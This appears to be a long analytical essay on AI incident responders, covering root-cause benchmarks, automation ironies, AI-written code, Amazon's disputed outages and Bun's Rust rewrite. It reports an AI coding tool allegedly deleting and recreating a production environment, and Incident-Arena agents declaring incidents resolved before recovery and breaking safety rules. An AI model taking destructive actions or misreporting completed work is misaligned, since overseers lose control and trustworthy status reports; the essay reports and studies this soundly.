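*ARFBench* (Xie, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an AI model can read graphs. It has 750 multiple-choice questions about 142 sets of measurements from 63 real incidents at Datadog, which sells monitoring software. The easiest questions ask whether a graph shows anything abnormal. Harder ones ask when the abnormality began or how large it was, and the hardest ask whether changes in two graphs are related and which came first.

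GPT-5 answered 62.7% correctly, the best result for a general-purpose model. Always choosing the most common answer to each type of question would have scored 45.1%. Two Datadog experts scored 72.7% on a quarter of the questions. The newest models tested were GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, so the results may understate what AI can do by late 2026.

Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (2025) requires the AI to diagnose 335 failures from three business systems, with 68 gigabytes of telemetry. For each failure, the AI has to identify one or more of the faulty component, the reason and the time the fault began. Components and reasons come from a fixed list, and the time must be right to within a minute. On the main score, an answer gets credit only if every requested item is right.

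The best system at OpenRCA's launch in January 2025 solved 11.3% of the cases. Later results depend heavily on how researchers present the evidence.

| How the AI received the evidence | Model | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| One prepared prompt | Claude Opus 5 | 10.5% |
| One prepared prompt | GPT-5.6 Sol | 10.6% |
| Summaries of abnormal readings, with tools for checking them | Two models | 40.6% to 43.9% |
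| Its own searches, as a general coding agent | GPT-5.5 | 44.9% |
| The same, with lessons from earlier incidents | GPT-5.5 | 58.0% |

The first two rows come from *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis* (2026), the third from Wang and colleagues, and the last two from Huang, Lyu and colleagues' *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (2026). The last two are averages across the three systems and cover only the most recent fifth of the cases, so they aren't strictly comparable with the others. Even so, when GPT-5.5 could investigate for itself, it solved about four times as many cases as GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model.

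The original benchmark, Jha and colleagues' *ITBench*, included live systems to repair as well as faults to diagnose. At launch, AI agents resolved 11.4% of its incident-response scenarios. A newer version, Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026), uses 59 recorded incidents in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines. The AI searches the records and lists the components suspected of causing the incident. If it misses any true cause, it scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the share of its list that is correct. For example, if there are two true causes and the AI lists both plus two wrong components, it scores 50%.

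When ITBench-AA launched in May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47%. By late November, Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* page listed GPT-5.6 Sol first with 56.2%, then Step 5 Preview with 55.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 52.5%. Longer investigations did not reliably produce better answers. At launch, GPT-5.5 averaged 31 steps and scored 46%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 83 steps and scored 30%. Models that kept searching tended to list symptoms as causes.

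AI agents score much higher on other benchmarks. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) reports that the best general-purpose agents found the faulty component in 77.6% to 79.6% of cases on RCABench, while OpenRCA's own specialised agent found it in 46.6%. In Edge Delta's *RCA Bench*, the AI has to find which of many recent code changes caused a failure. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon found it every time. The benchmark has only 36 scenarios, and Edge Delta, which built it, sells monitoring tools. But if the result holds more widely, AI responders could already do what most engineers try first, which is to look for a recent change.

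### Plausible but wrong

In one OpenRCA case, a telecom system slowed down at about 02:15. According to Huang and colleagues, the AI agent found the right period but blamed the slowdown on network errors at one machine, because the error count had jumped the most. That count was always erratic when the system was busy, so someone who knew the system would probably have ignored it. The real cause was a program that had run out of processor capacity, but the reading for that had risen less, from almost nothing.

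Engineers can be misled in the same way. On 15 June, an engineer at a large cloud company saw active database sessions fall from 391 to 52 and concluded that the database was closing its connections. Half an hour later, a colleague reported that fixing the database had not helped. The cause was a program whose processor use had risen from 1.6% to 98%, and restarting it ended the incident. The engineer wrote down that session counts fluctuate under load. Six days later, after a similar alert for another service, the same engineer checked processor use first, found the faulty program and restarted it. Two incidents are weak evidence, but this is a clear example of someone correcting a mental model in one incident and saving time in the next.

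Huang and colleagues built a tool that gives an AI agent this kind of experience. After each incident, an engineer enters the true cause. The tool then compares successful and failed diagnoses and writes short lessons, such as a warning not to rely on session counts alone. It keeps a lesson only if it improves results on the incidents it came from and doesn't worsen them on others. On OpenRCA with GPT-5.5, the plain agent scored 44.9%, the tool without lessons 42.6%, and the tool with lessons 58.0%, so the gain came from the lessons. Averaged over four models and two benchmarks, lessons raised accuracy from 41.4% to 59.0%.

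Gopal and Krishnan found a similar effect when they kept the evidence fixed and changed only the instructions. Their AI solved 11 of 78 cases when told to follow a five-step method. It solved 28 when they added rules about which readings indicate which fault, drawn from failures in a related system with the same layout. When they removed the five steps instead, it solved 22, although that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Much of the method's harm seems to have come from a step that told the AI to favour whichever problem had started first.

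These results suggest that an AI responder needs an accurate understanding of the particular system for much the same reason people do. General intelligence and a sensible procedure were not enough. The technicians described earlier also needed knowledge of their equipment, but they seemed to benefit more from a good search method than the AI did. Perhaps a capable model already has a reasonable method, and a rigid procedure disrupts it.

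An AI responder can also reach the right answer for poor reasons. *DataTrace* (2026) notes that on a successor to OpenRCA that also checks the chain of reasoning, the evidence did not support a large share of the correct answers. Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026), in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, sorted the reasoning errors of six models into 16 kinds, some of which predicted whether the final answer would be right. A correct answer with poor reasoning is harmless if the human responder only needs to know which program to restart, but more dangerous if they learn from the explanation and rely on it in the next incident.

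### Repairing a live system

A correct diagnosis does not always lead to a correct repair. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which AI models chose an invalid recovery action for 39.5% to 62% of the incidents they had diagnosed correctly. It cites another in which human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of faults in a live database, while the best automated system repaired 17.9%.

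Their own benchmark has 20 tasks on working copies of three applications: a workplace chat service, an online shop and a business management system. The researchers introduce faults while simulated customers keep using the application, and the AI has an hour to repair the service. The AI passes only if the service runs normally for three minutes after it finishes, the repair survives a restart or a repeat of the trigger, and it hasn't changed anything off limits.

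The best combination of model and setting passed 64.3% of the time. Averaged across each model's settings, GPT-6 Astra passed 59% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54%. Fu and colleagues designed the tasks to expose weaknesses in leading models, so these rates probably understate how well AI would do on ordinary incidents.

The agents were fast, taking their first correct action after a median of 3.3 minutes. In 55% of runs, they made every change in the reference solution, but only 59% of those runs passed. In about half of those that failed, the agent declared the incident over before the service had fully recovered, for instance when a queue had not emptied or the fault had left duplicate records. In most of the rest, the agent broke a safety rule, sometimes by changing a setting again after it had been fixed.

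Raising the computing effort from the lowest setting to the highest increased the average pass rate only from 39.2% to 43.8% and more than doubled the cost.

An engineer who knew how long the queue should take to empty could have prevented many of the early declarations. Recovery was also the harder part of Google's 2025 outage. If AI responders make diagnosis faster, knowing how a system behaves during recovery could become the more valuable part of a human responder's mental model.

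### Do AI responders shorten real outages?

Benchmark scores don't show how much time a company would save, because that depends on how quickly people can reject a wrong answer. Suppose an engineer would need 40 minutes to find a fault alone, and an AI responder immediately suggests a cause that is right half the time. If checking the suggestion takes ten minutes, the average falls to 10 + (0.5 × 40) = 30 minutes. If checking takes 30 minutes, as it did with the database at the cloud company, the average rises to 50. The same AI can therefore speed up one team and slow down another that knows its system less well.

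To measure the effect in production, a company would have to use an AI responder in a random half of its incidents and compare the time to mitigate. Going by Benninghoff's simulations, 100 incidents in each half would be enough to detect a halving of that time but not a small improvement. The results for Meta's DrP can't replace this experiment, because experts coded its investigation steps in advance. Huang and colleagues also used 88 confirmed anomalies from the cloud company, but they measured accuracy, computing cost and the tool's running time, not how long customers were affected.

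Benchmarks also leave out some of the worst conditions in a real outage. OpenRCA gives the AI the half-hour in which the fault occurred, with intact records. In the Slack and Roblox outages, an AI responder would have lost some of its evidence, because the monitoring failed along with the service.

An AI responder would also add dependencies. Most companies reach a language model over a network, through a supplier whose computers may run in the same cloud as the failing service. The AI responder also needs working logins to search the records. During Facebook's 2021 outage, an AI responder inside the company's network would have been cut off along with the other internal tools, and one outside could not have connected. A company can keep a second AI responder on separate equipment, but somebody has to notice the dependency, which is another strange loop, before the outage.

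### Bainbridge's ironies

If AI responders handle the incidents they can solve, people will get the rest. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. She argued that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the parts they did not know how to automate. The operator must then watch the machine and take over when it fails.

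Bainbridge gave several reasons why people would do this badly. Skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has only been monitoring may no longer be skilled. People also remember knowledge more easily if they use it often, and learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results. Kessel and Wickens's cursor experiment supports this last point.

An operator who takes over must also know what the process is doing at that moment. Bainbridge noted that plant operators came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. If an AI responder called an engineer after trying and failing for an hour to fix an incident, she would have no such time to prepare. Like any expert who joins an incident late, she would first have to catch up, including on what the AI's attempted repairs had changed.

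Bainbridge also suspected that the automation of her day worked partly because its operators had once done the job by hand. The next generation would not have that experience. Her last irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the most investment in operator training.

A hypothetical company has 80 routine incidents a year, which take engineers 30 minutes each, and 20 difficult ones, which take four hours each. An AI responder resolves each routine incident in ten minutes, saving 80 × 20 = 1,600 minutes a year, but can't resolve the difficult ones. If engineers' lack of practice makes each difficult incident more than 80 minutes (a third) longer, the company loses more time than it saves. This calculation treats every minute as equally harmful. If long outages do more damage per minute, a smaller loss of skill would cancel the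 benefit.

### The evidence on people out of the loop

Endsley and Kiris tested part of Bainbridge's argument in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Participants made navigation decisions for a simulated car journey with different amounts of help from an expert system, a program that applies written rules. One group decided alone, one received recommendations, one had to approve the system's choice, one could only veto it, and one left every decision to the system. Then the system failed, and everyone had to decide alone.

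People who had worked under full automation took longer to make decisions after the failure than people who had worked manually, and partial automation slowed people less. Participants' answers to questions during the task suggested that this was because those under full automation understood less of what the on-screen information meant for the journey, even though they had noticed it about as well as the others. Similarly, an engineer who watches an AI responder's messages scroll past might remember the graphs but not know why the service is failing.

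This was a laboratory experiment, so it shows what happens when people stop thinking actively about a task, but not how years without practice affect their skills. The long-term effect could be larger, and it is the one that matters most to a company that uses AI responders for years.

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014). As the degree of automation rose, people and machines together did better on routine work, and people's workload tended to fall. However, performance when the automation failed got worse, and people had a poorer grasp of the situation. These harms were most likely when automation went beyond analysing information to choosing actions.

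The meta-analysis summarised the effects by their statistical significance, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. It can't be used to estimate how many minutes a lack of practice would add to an outage. The experiments also involved tasks such as process control and flying, where the operator usually has to respond within seconds or minutes.

Still, the boundary they found matters for designing AI responders. Engineers still have to interpret the results if a tool only gathers graphs and lists possible causes, but not if it recommends or carries out a rollback. By this evidence, the first kind of tool should do less harm to engineers' understanding, but it would also lose some of the speed that makes automation attractive in routine incidents.

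### Could the AI teach the responder?

Bainbridge was writing about automation that couldn't explain itself, but an AI responder can answer questions. In some respects, it could also have a better picture of the system than any engineer. It could read every change the day somebody makes it, search thousands of old postmortems in a few minutes, and follow a request through programs owned by a dozen teams. Rapid changes to the system are less of an obstacle for software that can look up the current configuration whenever it needs to.

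An AI responder could also make it less disruptive to bring in other people. An expert who joins late could ask the AI for a summary of the symptoms, the ideas already ruled out and the effects of each action, without interrupting anyone already working on the incident.

Some evidence suggests that people and AI could correct each other. When GPT-5 got an ARFBench question wrong, at least one of the two experts got it right 79% of the time. Of the 23 questions that both experts got wrong, GPT-5 answered 11 correctly. Xie and colleagues calculate that someone who always picked the right answer when either a model or an expert had found it would score 87.2%, compared with the experts' 72.7%. That is an upper limit, because a real engineer would sometimes trust the wrong answer, especially if the AI's explanation was fluent and she didn't know the system well.

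The lessons in Huang and colleagues' tool are in ordinary text, so engineers could read them too. The note about database session counts would be as useful to a new colleague as to an AI agent. Huang and colleagues tested whether the lessons improved the AI's diagnoses and did not test whether people learned from them. The coding experiments suggest that people learn more by asking for explanations than by asking for solutions, but during an outage an engineer has good reason to ask for the solution.

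Researchers could test directly whether an AI responder teaches engineers about a system by having three groups handle a series of staged incidents: one with an AI that explains its reasoning, one with an AI that only gives instructions, and one with no AI. All three groups would then work without AI to fix a new fault in the same system. If the first group restored service as fast as the third, its engineers would have avoided the slow work of diagnosis in the earlier incidents and still gained the understanding that such work usually provides.

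## How would recovery fare if AI designed the system and its operators did not understand it?

If AI designed an online service and the on-call engineers understood it poorly, most incidents would probably end as quickly as they do now, but the few difficult ones could last several times as long. This is a projection. Companies already run large amounts of AI-written code, and some have let AI agents change live systems, but published accounts of these cases contain little information about how long responders spent looking for causes.

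### Three situations

How well engineers understand a system depends partly on how much of the work AI does. Suppose the online shop's engineers plan the checkout program, the payment program and the queue between them, and an AI model writes the code. The engineers may not know every line, but they know how the parts interact and why they divided the shop's software this way.

If the AI model also chooses the design, it sets details such as how long the checkout waits for a payment, and the engineers may not know why that length was chosen. An AI that also operates the shop might shorten the wait without anyone on call knowing.

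AI-written code is already common in production. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a business-software company that labelled about 90% of its code changes as AI-authored by April 2026, up from almost none before mid-2025. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers, and reports traceable AI use in 17% of code changes by the end of the study. The true share is probably higher, because engineers can paste in AI-written code without leaving a trace.

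It is harder to tell how often AI chooses the design, because a label marking a code change as AI-generated doesn't show who decided on the design. People have no doubt built small applications by describing what they wanted to an AI model and accepting the result, but there is little published evidence of a large online service whose overall design came from one.

AI agents sometimes operate live systems, with access people have given them. Amazon's engineers reportedly let one change part of the company's cloud business in December 2025. At the company that He and colleagues studied, some changes began to go through AI review and automatic approval, so they could reach the main code without anyone reading them. None of these cases combines all three situations in a large service.

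### Disputed incidents at Amazon

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, failed in one region of mainland China. The Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make certain changes, and that the tool chose to "delete and recreate the environment". According to a news report carried by WIXX, an American radio station, the Financial Times put the interruption at 13 hours.

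Amazon blames user error. It says someone misconfigured an access role, which could have caused the same trouble with any developer tool or a manual change. It describes the event as extremely limited, affecting one service in one of its 39 regions, and says no customers contacted it about the interruption. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* records both versions.

The newspaper's article, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, also quotes employees who said that AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval. Amazon replied that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. The company now requires peer review for access to production systems.

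These accounts are compatible. Incorrect permissions can explain why the change was possible, but Kiro may still have made a change that an engineer who knew the system would have avoided. People also delete things by mistake, as Amazon says, so the incident can't show that AI agents do so more often.

There is no good evidence about whether poor understanding slowed the recovery. Amazon's statement has no timeline, and the press reports focus on who or what was to blame. If the tool did delete the environment, the engineers may have known what was wrong within minutes and spent the remaining hours rebuilding it. They may also have spent much of that time working out what had been there before.

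According to The Decoder, employees told the Financial Times about another incident, involving an assistant called Amazon Q Developer. A senior employee said that engineers had let an AI agent "resolve an issue without intervention" and that the resulting outages were small but foreseeable. Amazon denies that a second event affected AWS. If the employee is right, an AI responder caused an outage while trying to fix a problem, but nothing is known about how the engineers recovered.

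The next dispute concerned Amazon's shopping website, which had four high-severity incidents in one week in March 2026. During one of them, customers could not check out, see prices or reach their account information for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) recounts the Financial Times's report that an internal document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. Someone removed the phrase before the meeting the document was written for.

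Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon argues that the real cause was unrelated to AI, because its systems let one team's mistake spread too far. It attributes the six-hour outage to a faulty code deployment, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon calls engineers to address issues caused by use of AI tools*.

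Part of the disagreement may be about wording. A change that an engineer makes on an AI tool's advice is "AI-assisted" even if the engineer writes every line. Amazon can check records that outsiders can't, but it also sells AI tools and has a reason to play down their role. The deleted phrase is evidence that someone at the company suspected a pattern, though they could have been wrong.

In the wiki incident, the most relevant one here, the engineer relied on an AI tool for knowledge of the system, and the tool's information was out of date. Someone who knew that part of the system well might have rejected the advice. This is evidence that poor understanding can help start an incident, but none of the accounts shows when responders found the cause or whether gaps in their knowledge delayed them.

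NDTV, citing documents seen by Business Insider, reported that Amazon later began a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems, under which engineers must document their changes and get two reviews before deploying them. Amazon denies adding approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. Both accounts could be true if the new rules apply to all engineers.

### Twice as many changes, with less human review

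He and colleagues followed their company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked the engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before anyone adds them to the main code. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

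The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Reverts, which undo earlier changes, often because something has gone wrong, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

This is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. However, the workload of on-call engineers depends on how many changes are faulty, whatever share of the total they make up. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times their earlier level while pull requests rose to 1.8 times, so a company's revert rate can fall while its responders get more work. Bug fixes rose to 2.6 times their earlier level, though the researchers can't tell whether developers were correcting old faults or new ones.

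Counting reverts is also a poor way to measure incidents. An engineer may revert a change before it harms any customer, and responders may end an outage without reverting anything. He et al. warn that their measures miss incidents and long-term difficulty maintaining the code.

The change in review may matter more for future outages. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. People left written comments on 21% of pull requests, down from 39%.

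The company was also producing 3.1 times as many pull requests, so the number that no human reviewed grew much faster than these percentages suggest. For every 100 pull requests the company used to make, 11 had no human review. It now makes 310 in the same time, and 32% of those, or 99, have none. That is about nine times as many, assuming both comparisons start from the same period.

Reviewers learn about a system by reading other people's changes, so less human review probably means fewer engineers know how it works. The study did not test the engineers' knowledge, though, and a reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it carefully.

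*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* also reports fewer human comments per thousand lines of code. People typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-assisted changes than of others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. This difference disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests a few very productive contributors may have caused it, and that reviewers don't generally neglect a change just because AI wrote it.

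Google's DORA programme studies how well organisations deliver software. Its 2025 report put AI adoption at 90%, according to He and colleagues, who point out that DORA's standard measures assume people write the code. A company could release changes quickly and revert few of them, and so do well on these measures, while its engineers understood less and less of its code. The company might notice the problem only during an incident that its engineers could not end with a rollback.

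The company in the study is atypical because it placed no limits on spending on AI tools and let its developers choose when to start using them. He and colleagues regard its gain in output as an upper bound for the industry rather than an average. Its record on reverts may be just as unrepresentative.

### Translating Bun in 11 days

Bun runs programs written in JavaScript. Jarred Sumner began writing it in 2021 in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves. Memory management errors regularly made Bun crash or waste memory. In May 2026 an AI model translated all 535,496 lines into Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many of these errors.

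*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner did the rewrite in 11 days with an early version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in the project's success.

Sumner kept Bun's existing design. He spent about three hours with Claude preparing a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust, then tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each file, one copy wrote the translation, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth made corrections. Sumner watched, read much of the code himself, and merged the result only after it had passed Bun's whole test suite, which makes more than a million checks.

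The translated program is in wide use. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has run on it since 17 June. To check this, Willison (2026) searched Claude Code for traces of the new version and found the names of 563 files. Prisma (2026), a company that hosts other people's applications, had seen memory leaks in the old version and database connections that failed to recover after a pause. In its tests, the Rust version worked perfectly under the same conditions. The first stable release, *Bun 1.4* (2026), followed on 20 August.

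The translation introduced 19 known faults, all of which the team has fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, Bun's Zig code used assertions, commands that check that something is true, which ran in every version of the program, but the Rust command that replaced them runs only in the developers' test version. One of these assertions also added a file to a list used by Bun's development server. The version that users received no longer added the file, so some of their projects stopped updating properly.

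Another fault came from a placeholder value. Bun keeps a list of long file names and stores the overflow in blocks, each with room for 2,048 names in the Zig version. The translation set the block size to 64, with a comment marking it as temporary. That cut the maximum number of names from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded.

Sumner explains both faults by comparing the new code with the old. He doesn't say whether a person or Claude found them, or how long it took. Either way, the old code would have helped a great deal, because it showed what the program was supposed to do. Engineers would have no such reference for a system that AI had designed from scratch.

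The same faults are also a reason to qualify Sumner's claim that anyone who understands the Zig code will understand the Rust version. A programmer who knew the old assertion well could easily have read the new one without noticing the difference. A mental model that was accurate for the old system was slightly wrong for the new one in places where nothing seemed to have changed.

The team used automatic tools to find some later problems. A fuzzer, which feeds a program unusual inputs, has tested Bun's parsers 100 billion times. It passes each fault to Claude, which reproduces it and proposes a fix for a person to review. This had led to about 15 proposed changes by July. According to *2026 W20* (2026), an independent summary of changes to Bun, the team also began using Miri, which checks how Rust code uses memory, and corrected a serious fault during that work.

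Other diagnoses needed better evidence first. *Bun hardens parsers, CSS, install, and runtime APIs* (2026) reports that a developer replaced the code that records what Bun was doing when it crashed, because the old records were unreliable in released versions. *Security hardening and crash fixes land* (2026) reports that two days earlier, the team had traced a rare crash to the way a memory manager reused space when many tasks ran at once. The team may have understood the program well but still had trouble seeing what it had done.

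The next release, *Bun v1.4.1* (2026), fixed 202 issues in September. That number doesn't measure the quality of the translation, because a list of fixes normally includes old faults as well as new ones.

The success of Bun's rewrite is mainly evidence about AI writing code to a human design. In *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely thinks that repeating it requires an engineer who knows the code very well and an extremely robust test suite, both of which Bun had. Bun is also a program that people install rather than an online service, so Sumner's account contains no outages whose lengths could be compared.

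### An invented example of recovery

Companies have observed AI writing most of their new code, people reviewing a smaller share of it, and no rise in the share of changes they revert. Nobody in these cases measured how quickly engineers restored a service they did not understand. A calculation can only project what would happen under stated assumptions.

Suppose a service has 100 incidents a year. A quick mitigation, such as a rollback or restart, ends 80 of them in 20 minutes each. An AI responder ends 60% of the other 20, or 12, in 30 minutes each. People have to end the remaining eight, which take them 180 minutes each if they understand the system and 720 if they don't.

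| What ends the incident | Number of incidents | Minutes each if people understand the system | Minutes each if they do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick mitigation | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| AI responder | 12 | 30 | 30 |
| People | 8 | 180 | 720 |
| Mean for all incidents | | 34 | 77 |

When operators understand the system well, the mean recovery time is ((80 × 20) + (12 × 30) + (8 × 180)) ÷ 100 = 34 minutes. When they don't, it is 77 minutes. The median is 20 minutes in both cases because more than half of incidents still end with a quick mitigation, so an engineer who judged the service by its typical incident would notice no difference.

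The eight hardest incidents account for 42% of the lost time when people understand the system and 75% when they don't.

This calculation leaves out the time lost on failed attempts. If responders spend 20 minutes on a quick mitigation before giving up, and the AI responder works for 30 minutes before they take over, both means rise by about six minutes, to 40 and 84. The increase would be larger if the failed attempts did damage or made the evidence harder to interpret.

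Without an AI responder, people who understood the system would have to end all 20 of the harder incidents, and the mean recovery time would be 52 minutes. The AI responder would therefore stop saving time on average if relying on it made the hardest incidents take people more than about 405 minutes, 2.25 times as long as before.

### Changing the assumptions

The 720-minute figure is the least certain because it assumes that poor understanding makes people four times slower, which no study of outages supports. In the experiment with planted errors, the ratio was about 1.3 for AI-assisted code and 2.7 for unseen code. Applying those ratios to the eight hard incidents gives means of 38 and 58 minutes. But the experiment used short pieces of code, which are much simpler than an online service, so the true ratio could be well outside this range.

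The success rates matter just as much, and AI could change them in either direction.

| Assumption changed | Mean if people understand the system | Mean if they do not |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 minutes | 77 minutes |
| Quick mitigation ends 95% of incidents | 24 minutes | 34 minutes |
| Quick mitigation ends 70% of incidents | 41 minutes | 106 minutes |
| AI responder ends 90% of the rest | 25 minutes | 36 minutes |

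An AI model might design systems that are simpler and easier to return to an earlier state. Few companies have made all their software crash-only, partly because of the work involved. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew Bun well would have needed about a year to translate it by hand, and says his team would never have done so. If AI makes such work much easier, companies could also add off switches, test their recovery procedures and separate important data from the programs that use it. In the example, raising the success rate of quick mitigation to 95% would make up for the whole loss of understanding.

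Bun's translation to Rust is some evidence that AI can remove an entire class of faults. When its developers packaged the same project 2,000 times, the old version used 6,745 megabytes of memory and the new one used 609. But Sumner chose Rust to remove those faults and decided how the translation should proceed. The claim that an AI model choosing a design on its own would prefer one that people could easily restore is a projection.

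AI might also lead to more programs, more connections between them and faster changes. The company that He and colleagues studied went from about 500 code repositories to more than 1,000 between 2024 and 2026, although AI may not have caused all of that growth. If each repository held one program, the number of possible pairs of programs would have roughly quadrupled, giving engineers more places to look when something went wrong.

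More frequent changes would increase the number of incidents as well as their length. In the example, 100 incidents with a mean of 34 minutes cause about 57 hours of disruption a year. If incidents increased by 40%, as reverts per developer did at that company, and people no longer understood the system, disruption would rise to about 180 hours a year. A company that tracked only its mean recovery time would miss the part of this increase that came from having more incidents.

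An AI responder might be better at repairing a system that AI designed, particularly if the designing model recorded its reasons. If it could end 90% of the incidents left after quick mitigation, human understanding would change mean recovery time by only 11 minutes. But a responder based on the same model might share the designer's mistaken assumptions. In Bun's translation, separate copies of Claude caught many errors in one another's work, but at least 19 faults still got through. Nobody has shown whether a different model would have caught more of them.

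The example also assumes that quick mitigation works equally well whether or not people understand the system. That is probably too generous if AI also operates the system. If AI agents have made dozens of changes since the last healthy state, a rollback may undo one that another program depends on. If poor understanding reduced the success rate of quick mitigation from 80% to 70%, the mean recovery time would rise from 34 minutes to 106 rather than 77, and the median would still be 20.

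## What keeps responders' mental models accurate, and what does it cost?

Companies can slow the loss of engineers' understanding of their systems by giving them time to study past failures, rehearse new ones and explain changes before release. This takes working hours every month, whether or not anything breaks. Google, Slack and others have described many faults and outdated documents they found this way, but not how much faster their engineers restored service afterwards.

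The practices build different kinds of knowledge.

| Practice | What engineers mainly learn |
|---|---|
| Reading other teams' postmortems | How parts have interacted in past failures, and what ended them |
| Acting out an incident | How to search, and which tools and people to turn to |
| Injecting a fault | Whether the system and its recovery tools behave as expected |
| Putting builders on call | How their own programs behave in real use |
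| Displaying interactions | Which programs depend on one another |
| Recording reasons and explaining changes | Why the system works the way it does |

### Reading about someone else's outage

*Responding to and Learning from Distributed Incidents* (Böschen, 2023) describes an outage that followed a GitLab upgrade. Böschen's team had put GitLab into maintenance mode, which stops anyone from changing its database. Soon users complained that their jobs weren't starting. The machines that run those jobs, called runners, had all disabled themselves. While the engineers were still investigating, the service recovered on its own, exactly an hour after the outage began.

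The engineers worked out the reason afterwards from the runners' source code and GitLab's documentation. Each runner requests work from GitLab every three seconds. In maintenance mode GitLab rejects these requests, and after three rejections a runner shuts down for an hour. Both facts were public, but the engineers had not known that maintenance mode could affect the runners for so long.

Böschen advises teams to record the timeline of an incident and the assumptions and hypotheses they made during it. An engineer elsewhere who reads this record before an upgrade could change the procedure and avoid an outage. Recovery times would not reflect this benefit, because no incident would occur.

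Google's *Accelerating SREs to On-Call and Beyond*, a chapter on training the engineers who keep its services running, warns that even the best postmortems don't help if they are filed away unread. Some Google teams therefore hold reading clubs, where everyone reads an interesting postmortem in advance and then discusses it, sometimes with its author. In other teams, the author recounts the outage and leads the discussion.

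Google believes this improves newcomers' mental models of its systems but gives no measurements. Huang and colleagues found that written lessons from past incidents helped an AI agent, but they did not test the lessons on people.

### The Wheel of Misfortune

Many Google teams act out an incident every week in an exercise called the Wheel of Misfortune. A game master chooses two engineers to play the primary and secondary responders and announces an alert. The engineers say what they would check or do, and the game master describes what they would see, while the rest of the team watches. A session lasts 30 to 60 minutes and may be based on an old outage or on a feature the team is about to launch.

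In the invented online shop, the game master might announce that checkouts are slow. If the responder asked for the number of payment requests, she would learn that it had tripled and would have to decide what to look at next. She would practise the search and learn how the checkout affects the payment program, while her colleagues might learn that the graph of payment requests exists.

The exercise can spread one engineer's knowledge to everyone else, but it can't correct a mistake they all share, because the game master decides what the imaginary graphs show. If he wrongly believes that restarting the checkout clears the queue, the responders will see the queue clear when they try it.

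Breaking real software avoids this problem. In Datadog's *The Journey to Chaos Engineering Begins With a Single Step*, engineers from the communications company Twilio describe a game day as a controlled exercise in which a "Master of Disaster" causes a failure and a team that knows an incident is coming follows its usual procedures. *Wargames on call training*, from the survey company Qualtrics, reports that a contest between a red team and a blue team took only a few hours of collective work and exposed problems that appear only under stress. The blue team also realised that it could have followed the red team's actions in the record of typed commands. Participants in a staged incident know that somebody caused it, a clue that responders to a real outage may not have.

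### Blocking one database out of a hundred

Google's *Emergency Response* describes a rehearsal that caused more disruption than planned. Engineers wanted to find any hidden dependencies on a test database, one of about a hundred within a larger system. They planned to block all access to it and see what stopped working. They had reviewed the plan thoroughly and expected limited effects.

Within minutes, reports came in from many services that employees and outside users could not reach important systems. The engineers assumed the test was responsible and stopped it. They then tried to undo the permissions change, but that failed too.

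They restored access to the database's copies instead, using a method they had already tested. Meanwhile, they asked developers to fix a fault in the shared code that programs used to reach the database, and some teams reconfigured their services to avoid the test database. Everything was working again within an hour.

Far more services depended on the test database than the engineers had thought, and they couldn't reverse the change as planned because they had never tried the rollback procedure in a test environment. Google fixed the shared code, began repeating the test periodically, and now requires engineers to test the rollback before any experiment of this size.

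This rehearsal corrected the engineers' model of how the services interacted, but it gave them little practice in diagnosis because they knew what they had just changed. If someone had accidentally blocked the database at night, the responders would first have had to discover the block. The exercise caused a real outage, but it may have prevented a longer one later.

### Writing down a prediction

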